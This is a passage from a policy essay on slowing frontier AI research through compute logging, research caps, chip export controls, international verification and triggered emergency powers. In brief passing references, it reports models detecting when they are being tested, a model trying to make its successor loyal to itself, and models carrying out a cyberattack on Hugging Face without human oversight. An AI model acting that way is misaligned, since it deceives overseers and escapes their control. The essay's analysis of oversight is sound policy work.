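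Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and which model it ran, if any. Some chips are always idle because they are spares, are broken or have only just arrived. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of computing power is idle and 64% goes to capabilities research. A developer that secretly ran its new model on the chips it reported as idle would have about a ninth as much computing power for forbidden research as it openly used for capabilities research. That might be enough to help a small group of researchers. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep errors to around 6%, even if the company tried hard to mislead the auditors.

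Companies could set up some of this much faster than legislators could pass a law. Anthropic didn't need permission for its trial, and METR's embedded staff could check whether it keeps to the 14-day wait. The trial could also show which tasks are hard to classify. For example, a safety team might use the new model to find a better training method that also makes future models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. If Anthropic counted it as safety work, its staff could do a good deal of capabilities research during the wait without breaking the rule.

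### A year or two, or many years

A delay reduces risk only if people do something useful with it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense for this reason. The models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models do behave badly in ways that researchers can study. Amodei therefore believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The delay would also give the public more time to decide how AI should be used.

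The waiting period Amodei proposes would not provide that much time. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. Gaining a full year would take at least 174 days, and probably longer, since each extra day achieves less. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, but the agency might have to do so within months if research is fully automated in 2027.

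How developers use a waiting period may matter as much as its length. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%. Rules that also slow capabilities research lower the probability by at most about one more percentage point when customers' losses are capped at a similar level.

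By that reasoning, Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff could do more good than the six-week delay. But the 75% and 25% are assumptions, and so is the rate at which safety research reduces risk. If safety researchers mainly need time to think, or to watch how models behave over long periods, extra computing power will help them less, and delay more, than this reasoning suggests.

Lifland thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from current AI systems. In the podcast Mowshowitz summarized, Christiano called for a pause that would depend on progress in safety rather than on a length of time.

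These views conflict less than they seem to, because people are aiming for different levels of risk. Halving a 25% risk would reduce it greatly but still leave about a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe. But in November, Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", without suggesting that this would take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement rather than a calculation. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment give some reason to think that a few extra months would not be enough.

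The answer affects whether the United States could slow down alone. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up between about a third and two thirds of a lead of six to twelve months. But they might slow down too because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is computing power for AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A delay of a few months therefore seems unlikely to end the American lead.

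A slowdown lasting many years would outlast that lead, so Lifland thinks it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate the agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent a takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. A year might also be too short to negotiate and verify an agreement with China.

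## Oversight of computing power

Waiting periods, longer slowdowns and agreements with China all depend on knowing what developers' computers are doing. Computing power is easier to watch than anything else that goes into AI. A researcher can take an idea to another company, but a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. It has to order the chips and secure the power many months ahead. A government can therefore act on computing power before a model exists, and long before that model could affect growth or wages.

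Most later work builds on the argument of Sastry, Heim, Belfield and others (2024) that computing power is well suited to oversight. Large data centres are hard to hide, and chips can be counted. Governments can also keep chips from people, which they can't do with an algorithm once somebody has published it. Finally, a few firms control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists similar properties, but adds that the power to withhold chips also makes them a source of dispute, since some countries already restrict exports.

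Thresholds on training computation and controls on chip exports are already law. Verified reports on how developers use their chips, and caps on the share used for research, are still proposals, but they would more directly affect a developer's decision to automate its research.

### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) for training a model, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶. For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about a month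 and 10²⁶ in about ten months.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2024 legal analysis, treats the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy for risk. Lawmakers can specify an exact amount, whereas a phrase such as "advanced systems" would invite argument, and developers can work out how much they will use before training starts.

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in just over two years a developer can match this year's 10²⁶-operation model using about 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same capabilities, and each reduction would also bring more small developers under the rules.

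A threshold on training also misses most research. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 experiments of 10²³ operations each. Together they use 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold, but each experiment uses only 1% of the threshold amount. If the experiments lead to a better training method, the developer has made its most important progress without training any model that the law covers. These thresholds don't count the computing power that AI agents use while doing research, either. Regulators can use the thresholds to decide which companies to watch, but to follow the research, somebody has to account for all of a company's computing power.

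### Where the chips go

US export controls are meant to keep the best chips away from Chinese developers. As of 9 December 2026, Congress was close to tightening them. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. According to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), the text includes language from three export-control bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act.

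The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Officials already consider sales of the older H200 case by case. A month earlier, Reuters had described the three measures only as possible additions to the defence bill (2026, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then appeared at a hearing. According to The Business Times (2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*), lawmakers of both parties questioned whether the company's leaders had obeyed export law, which pushed Congress to back the package. Beijing had objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to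 global supply chains*).

A ban on sales works only if the chips stay with approved buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling controlled H100s at a Shenzhen market, although Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting chips.

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch such smuggling by checking where chips are. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another chip could reply for it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that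 the method's developers have demonstrated it on H100s.

Lawmakers have changed their minds about how quickly to require location checks. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make them compulsory. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would also have accepted other methods, including regular visits by auditors and certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. A June 2026 amendment in the US House of Representatives (2026) starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them, which doesn't constrain anybody by itself. Almost nineteen months passed between the original bill and the negotiated defence text, so location checks already had a long lead time before any chip had to report its position.

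The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that hackers could exploit the functions the bill would add to chips. In reply, the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill does not require a kill switch or any feature that hinders the chip. This reply addresses remote control better than it addresses bugs, since even harmless location software can have security flaws. Sending auditors to data centres avoids this problem, but governments would have to hire and train enough of them.

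Neither export controls nor location checks affect what an American developer does with chips it owns legally. The developer could be using a chip in Texas that reports its position correctly to answer customers' questions or to help design the next frontier model. The controls mainly influence how far behind Chinese developers are, and so how long American ones could slow down without losing their lead.

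### Accounting for every chip

Verified disclosure would show how a developer divides its computing power. It would start from the job logs that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026. The logs would record who ran each job and on which chips. They would also record the code and data used in research jobs and, for work done by an AI model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training.

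The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and classify each job. Any work that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, experiments, preparing data and running the AI agents that do these tasks. AI systems would classify most jobs, and people would check some of them.

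Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its totals along with its methods, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps thirty projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. It would choose these at random, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing power classified this way really went to capabilities research, there would be a 96% chance that the thirty included at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would fall to 45%. So one report would probably expose large-scale cheating, provided the auditor recognised capabilities research when it appeared, but a small amount could go unnoticed for a while.

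It can be difficult to tell from a log what a computing job is for. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log is a job that runs an evaluation script on a set of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that models learn from. The job might be a safety test, or a check that the tasks are ready for training the next model. An auditor would need to read the code, ask the researcher and find out what happened to the results.

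Dean and Larsen suggest putting these reports in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires. They would later move the reports to financial disclosures, where false statements have more serious consequences. A developer could begin without a new law and start logging well before its auditors were ready to certify the totals. Disclosure would let investors, employees and rivals see whether a company that promised to slow down had done so, though it would not slow research by itself.

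### From 64% to 15%

Here is Dean and Larsen's example of a developer before and after a research compute cap, with the total for capabilities set at 20%:

| Use of computing power | No cap | Capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, with no use in training | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% | 11% |
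| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before the cap, 66% of the developer's computing power helps to improve capabilities. A 15% cap, the level Dean and Larsen used for their estimate of a one-year delay, would reduce that by a factor of 4.4. On Cotra's assumption that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of both labour and computing power, the cap would slow research more as the developer automated it. If the same people kept working, cutting experiments by a factor of 4.4 would slow discovery to a little under half its previous rate. If AI agents did all the research, they would run on the capped chips too, so labour would fall by the same factor and discovery would slow to less than a quarter of its previous rate.

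The cap also loosens as the developer buys more chips. If a company's computing power triples every year, then after about 16 months 15% of the total will equal the amount it originally used for capabilities. By then an uncapped rival of the same size would have 4.4 times as much for research. This rough calculation estimates the lag in computing power, not in capabilities, but it suggests that a delay of about a year is plausible. Dean and Larsen call their figure a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

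A limit on the absolute amount would not loosen in this way. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests as one option a cap at 10% of what a company spent on computing power at the end of 2026. If the company's total spending on computing power tripled each year at constant prices, the cap would equal about 3% of its total after one year and about 1% after two.

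When the cap starts also matters. In August, Lifland and colleagues modelled a stricter cap starting when AI could fully automate software engineering. Customers would get 70% of a developer's computing power, published safety research 25%, and capabilities research 5%. They assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. They warned that a constant percentage gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, but that extra time is most useful later, when models are more dangerous and could also help with safety research. Waiting periods slow the later stage more, so a cap and a waiting period work well together.

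California's SB 27 would combine them from 1 April 2027. That is very fast for legislation, but Lifland and colleagues note that Kokotajlo's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage.

### Getting around the cap

A capped developer could continue its research by paying another company to generate training data or run practice tasks for its models. It could also learn from its customers' conversations, which would put some of the computing power reserved for customers to use in research. Lifland and colleagues propose that developers agree to do neither. The rule would also have to cover data that a company had stockpiled before the cap began.

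Misclassified work is harder to deal with, because much safety research also improves capabilities. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding most disputes over classification by having companies publish what their safety computing power produces. A company that secretly used it for capabilities research would then pay for the research and share the benefits with its rivals. But publication could make the safety work less useful, because a company wouldn't want to test its best confidential methods in work it had to publish. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

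Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat than disclosure alone. The 6% error they hope to achieve with stronger auditing is still large compared with a 15% cap. If the error is 6% of the company's total computing power, a developer that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

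SB 27 has weaker checks. Independent verification would begin on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then, each developer would choose how to measure its computing power, so one with several kinds of chip could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. The cap also applies only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion in a year on research involving models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. A company might therefore escape the cap by using smaller models, which could also undermine the bill's waiting period.

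### Capping research or blocking unsafe models

Amodei is less keen on caps than on blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their abilities. A cap slows safe and dangerous work equally, and a developer that stays under a 15% cap could still use a misaligned model to build its successor. A rule based on a safety case would block that model without slowing harmless research.

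Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. The decision whether to allow a model would then rest on contested judgements, with strong commercial pressure to allow it, and companies could continue much as before with official approval. Stopping only when a model looks dangerous may also be too late, like braking just before a cliff edge when you aren't sure how well the brakes work. Thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model even if its developer never deployed it. Rivals also have less reason to believe a company that promises to stop later than one that has already slowed down.

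The events of 2026 support Westover on the quality of the evidence. OpenAI's safety case in September relied on a false assumption about internet access, and METR found Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate. But weak evidence could also lead a strict regulator to stop development altogether, if it found no safety case convincing, and Westover accepts that this regime might pause AI for too long. The result depends on who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear.

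People at the AI Futures Project have seen merit in both approaches. In August, Lifland and colleagues called limits on risk their best guess at the ideal system. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. If assessors caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, they could have the company withdraw the model, whereas a cap would only slow the work. The group's illustrative limit was a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month. If three companies stayed at that limit for a year and a half, the combined chance would be 42%, which shows how little safety the group expected the United States to achieve alone. They also thought assessors would need time to become competent, while the government could order a simple pause or cap with little preparation.

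A cap is therefore the better rule to start with, because an auditor can check it without first working out how to prove a model safe. The government would still need the power to block a particular model, which Lifland supports despite doubting the evidence officials would rely on. Blocking also requires much of the same accounting as a cap, because a developer could otherwise train a banned model in secret. And if officials block only training runs, better methods will accumulate until training resumes, which Lifland calls a "software overhang".

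Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people support pacing without agreeing on what it means, and predicts that policymakers will hastily adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one. A cap that sets a percentage, defines research and provides for an auditor is at least specific enough for its opponents to criticise in detail.

### How long the United States could slow down alone

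Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months. If American developers stopped, they estimate, China would need about a year to catch up because it would have less to copy. On this view, the United States would gain about a year at most by acting alone.

Amodei is slightly more optimistic. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, quotes him saying that if each side slowed itself and the United States blocked theft and chip shipments to China, there was a strong chance of gaining "at least an extra year or two". Chip controls and better security would therefore help create time for a slowdown at home. Iyer worries that this extra time might produce false confidence. Models increasingly detect when somebody is testing them, so developers could slow down for a year, see good test results and discover the problem much later.

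josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country doesn't work, because the other has every reason to continue. Lifland and colleagues accept the danger but would still start at home. China might follow, American companies would learn how to carry out a slowdown, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary cap. It doesn't help anyone who thinks that making AI safe will take ten years.

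### Plan A and Plan S

Two proposed agreements are meant to provide that longer period. Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States, China and other countries would slow frontier development together and continue it under shared rules. All AI research would be public, which would make cheating easier to spot and much less rewarding.

Under Plan S, a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The agreement would limit the size of training runs. It would also limit research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on training alone. Governments would track chips and check how they were being used.

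Verification between states is harder than auditing a company. An American auditor can interview employees, protect whistleblowers and count on courts to punish lies, but a government could order its employees to lie, tamper with the hardware in its own data centres or interfere with chips during manufacture. Lifland and colleagues therefore want physical checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between machines. Training a large model involves far more of this traffic than answering customers' questions, so inspectors might confirm that a data centre was only serving customers without reading what the customers wrote. The distinction isn't perfect, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

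The United Nations thought in 2025 that countries could verify the amount and allocation of computing power immediately or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the tools for checking what chips were computing still weren't ready by December 2026. An agreement to stop training immediately would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for ordinary work, which would make an agreement much easier to accept. These tools take years to develop but don't require a treaty first, so there is a good case for funding them now.

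Even under a working agreement, some chips might remain in places that inspectors didn't know about. Countries would also keep accumulating chips that they weren't using for research, and they could start using them all at once if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side could win a sudden race with its stockpile. If China refused any deal, Lifland would fall back on Plan B, which Westover describes as sabotage. Under that plan, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could while staying ahead, and would try to slow China down.

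### Power, privacy and lost benefits

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that badly designed control of computing power could threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. A government that decides who may use chips could favour its friends. Lifland and colleagues think a uniform cap is less open to this abuse than safety cases, because everyone has to meet the same number and an exception would be easier to notice. But a uniform percentage also helps to keep companies in their current order. If one company has five times as many chips as another, 15% of its chips is more than the smaller company would have for research if it used 66% of its own. Exempting small developers would help them compete, but would also create another way around the cap.

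Auditing creates a privacy problem because research done through a customer's account can look like any other conversation. Dean and Larsen would log what customers and models write to each other, except where a customer has a contract under which the developer keeps no data. Auditors would know less about those accounts, which would protect confidential business but also let a cheating developer hide research there. Lifland and colleagues suggest using AI auditors whose memories can be wiped after they report. That would reduce the number of people who read private conversations, but customers would have to trust the company or the government to wipe the memories.

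Slowing research also postpones its benefits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists faster growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that could be lost. IFP would shift resources away from automated research only after that research crossed a threshold for severe risk, and would use some of those resources to spread AI's existing benefits. Dean and Larsen's cap would also let customers use more of the AI that already exists, since in their example customers get more than twice as much computing power as before, but those customers would wait longer for newer AI.

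In Gan's model, the best source of computing power for safety research depends partly on how much finishing frontier AI would improve customers' services. If the improvement would be large, taking computing power from customers does less harm than cutting capabilities research, which would postpone the improvement. If it would be smaller, it makes sense to cut capabilities research as well. This complicates the case for a cap that gives most of the freed chips to customers. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show the value of a slowdown lasting many years.

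A cap on computing power is also harder to justify if AI changes the economy before it takes over research. The cap would hold back useful products while governments could still correct many mistakes. Verified disclosure would hold back those products much less, and it would give officials figures on research automation that companies now publish only by choice.

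## Legislation now, or powers that wait for a trigger

Only a law can force every frontier developer to accept an audit, a waiting period or a research cap. But legislatures are slow, and several forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Some legislators therefore want Congress to create a power now that officials could use only after someone observes a dangerous capability or a serious incident.

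### From a bill to a duty

The main laws that already cover frontier developers took between one year and more than four to have any effect:

| Law | Introduced | Signed | First duties for frontier developers | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
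| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 months |

California's law looks quick partly because the state had already spent most of a year debating a stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, about as long as New York. Both states' laws mainly require reports. A law that could stop a training run would probably meet more resistance.

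Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. The next Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill the current one leaves unfinished. Democrats will control both houses, and Parekh notes that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. They will still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

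The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. If they reintroduce it on the first day of the new Congress and Trump signs it nearly nine months later, as long as SB 53 took, it would become law at the end of September 2027. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish safety frameworks that met them. The frameworks would be due in September 2028, later than every date in the AI Futures Project's six estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The law would influence that decision only if the forecasts are too early, which they may well be.

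Congress can act much faster after a disaster. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But legislators can't count on a disaster happening before the key decisions, and a law written in six weeks may be a bad one.

### What the federal proposals could stop

A government that can block only public release can't stop a developer from using a model to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act would go further. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or its internal use, in four steps:

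1. Officials or a licensed outside auditor conclude that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who reaches that conclusion must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there isn't time.
3. A final order requires a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.
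4. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for disobeying at $10 million per violation per day. It does not mention a delayed start for this power, so the Secretary could presumably use it as soon as the bill became law.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the order by using the restricted model to generate training data for a new one. The wording might not cover a new model if the restricted model wrote its training code, since writing the code is different from supplying the data.

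The main weakness is the trigger. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, requiring that the model help to make a weapon, commit a serious crime without human oversight, or evade control. If a company hands most of its research to a model it can't properly check, the resulting danger might not appear until several models later, and the Secretary would struggle to show that it was already "impending". So the power covers the early decision, but officials might never be able to use it in time.

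The bill's coverage would also shrink as training methods improved, because Commerce could raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft that relied on transparency, outside audits and whistleblower protection. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but recommended against passing it as written, partly because LawAI wanted stronger federal powers.

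Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of certain unsafe models. The senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The reported blocking power covers only release, but the duty might also influence training indirectly, because a company would have to show what it had done before release.

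Amodei's position changed over the year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted mandatory testing, including for automated research, and thought more aggressive rules might be necessary if the threat grew. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

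Amodei's November essay sets out five much stronger principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and limits on models whose safety lags behind their abilities. The government could block training and internal deployment as well as release whenever the risk to the public was unacceptable, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Parekh compares this to a licence to train.

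The strictest proposals are bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Either ban would cover training directly, but because developers already use AI throughout their research, legislators would have to decide how much AI assistance counts as self-improvement.

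None of these proposals was law in early December 2026:

| Proposal | What the government could stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use and release | Catastrophic risk is imminent | Introduced in July |
| Great American AI Act | Relied mainly on audits and disclosure | – | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiations | Release | Model is unsafe | Talks stalled in September |
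| House "kill switch" bill | Operation of a model | Certain emergencies | Announced in July |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A model | A court accepts that catastrophic risk is imminent | Private draft, under revision |
| Amodei's five principles | Training, internal use and release | Risk to the public is unacceptable | Outline in an essay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development | From the start | Introduced in September |

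### Waiting for a trigger

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the kill switch are both powers that wait for a trigger. Legislators would do the slow work in advance, and developers would feel little effect until somebody met the condition. Officials would know more by then about what the models could do and which safeguards had failed. If the danger turned out to be remote, the precaution would have burdened hardly anybody. People who disagree about when AI will automate research might still agree on what the government should do once it has.

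*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) similarly defends earlier policies, arguing that safety advocates asked for transparency laws, chip export controls and employment data partly to "tee up a fast reaction" later, since few policymakers would have accepted more at the time.

Whether it is better to wait depends on how reliably officials will notice the trigger. Let p be the chance that the dangerous decision comes while the law is in force, and q the chance that officials notice and act in time. Let B be the harm that a rule in force from the start would prevent if the decision came, and c what that rule would cost. The permanent rule is worth pB − c. A triggered power prevents the harm only if officials act, but also costs something only then, so it is worth pq(B − c). The triggered power is better if:

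c / B > p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If there is a 30% chance of an early decision, as in the earlier example, and a 50% chance that officials act in time, waiting for a trigger is better only if the permanent rule would cost more than 18% of the harm it prevents. If the chance that officials act in time rises to 90%, that threshold falls to 4%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make triggers less attractive. The results suggest requiring cheap measures such as disclosure from the start and keeping triggers for expensive ones such as stopping a training run. Someone who thinks the harm could be human extinction would want many of the expensive measures from the start too.

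There are good reasons to doubt that officials would act in time in 90% of cases. The trigger may be hidden inside a company, as the January break-in was until Anthropic searched its records again in August. The FRONTIER Act is meant to solve this by giving auditors access to unredacted records at any time. But Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, so the emergency power could exist for months before any auditor was licensed.

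Officials may also disagree about the evidence they see. A trigger set at a doubling in the pace of progress, for example, would fall in the middle of METR's range of estimates for Anthropic. Lifland would still rather give officials a blocking power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The FRONTIER Act would improve on the unpublished order against Claude Fable 5 in June, since the Secretary would have to publish a final order and explain it. The Act would also become the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but if the Secretary declined to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

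A trigger may leave too little time even when everyone accepts the evidence. If the trigger is that AI has fully automated research, the developer may be only months from a far more capable system. Legislators could choose an earlier sign, such as a sharp fall in the share of training changes that people review, but the earlier the sign, the less officials will have learned by waiting for it. Legislators could also make a rule take effect on a fixed date unless a regulator finds that the danger is still remote. Missing evidence would then lead to too much caution instead of too little.

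Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the law should settle in advance what evidence is enough to use emergency powers and who can use them, and that companies should rehearse shutdowns. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which supports the case for rehearsing to make sure they work.

### After the July incident

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu had a bill ready by the 23rd. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the attack.

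Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, but they had published a version of it seven weeks earlier. Much of the most detailed response to the incident therefore came from work begun before the incident. This is a good argument for drafting bills early, even if Congress isn't ready to pass them.

The proposals then slowed. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two committees. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their own bill the following week. A day later, they were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold,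 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked another Senate bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In November, three House members from both parties released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

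More than four months after the incident, Congress had turned none of this into law. The White House accord was voluntary, and the only changes that took effect were OpenAI's own. An incident that harmed more people might have led to a law, but this one was serious enough to make OpenAI stop some of its research.

Even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force in July, the Secretary might not have been able to use it. A model had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the behaviours the bill lists. But lawyers could have argued for weeks about whether the model also posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

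### How much delay to expect

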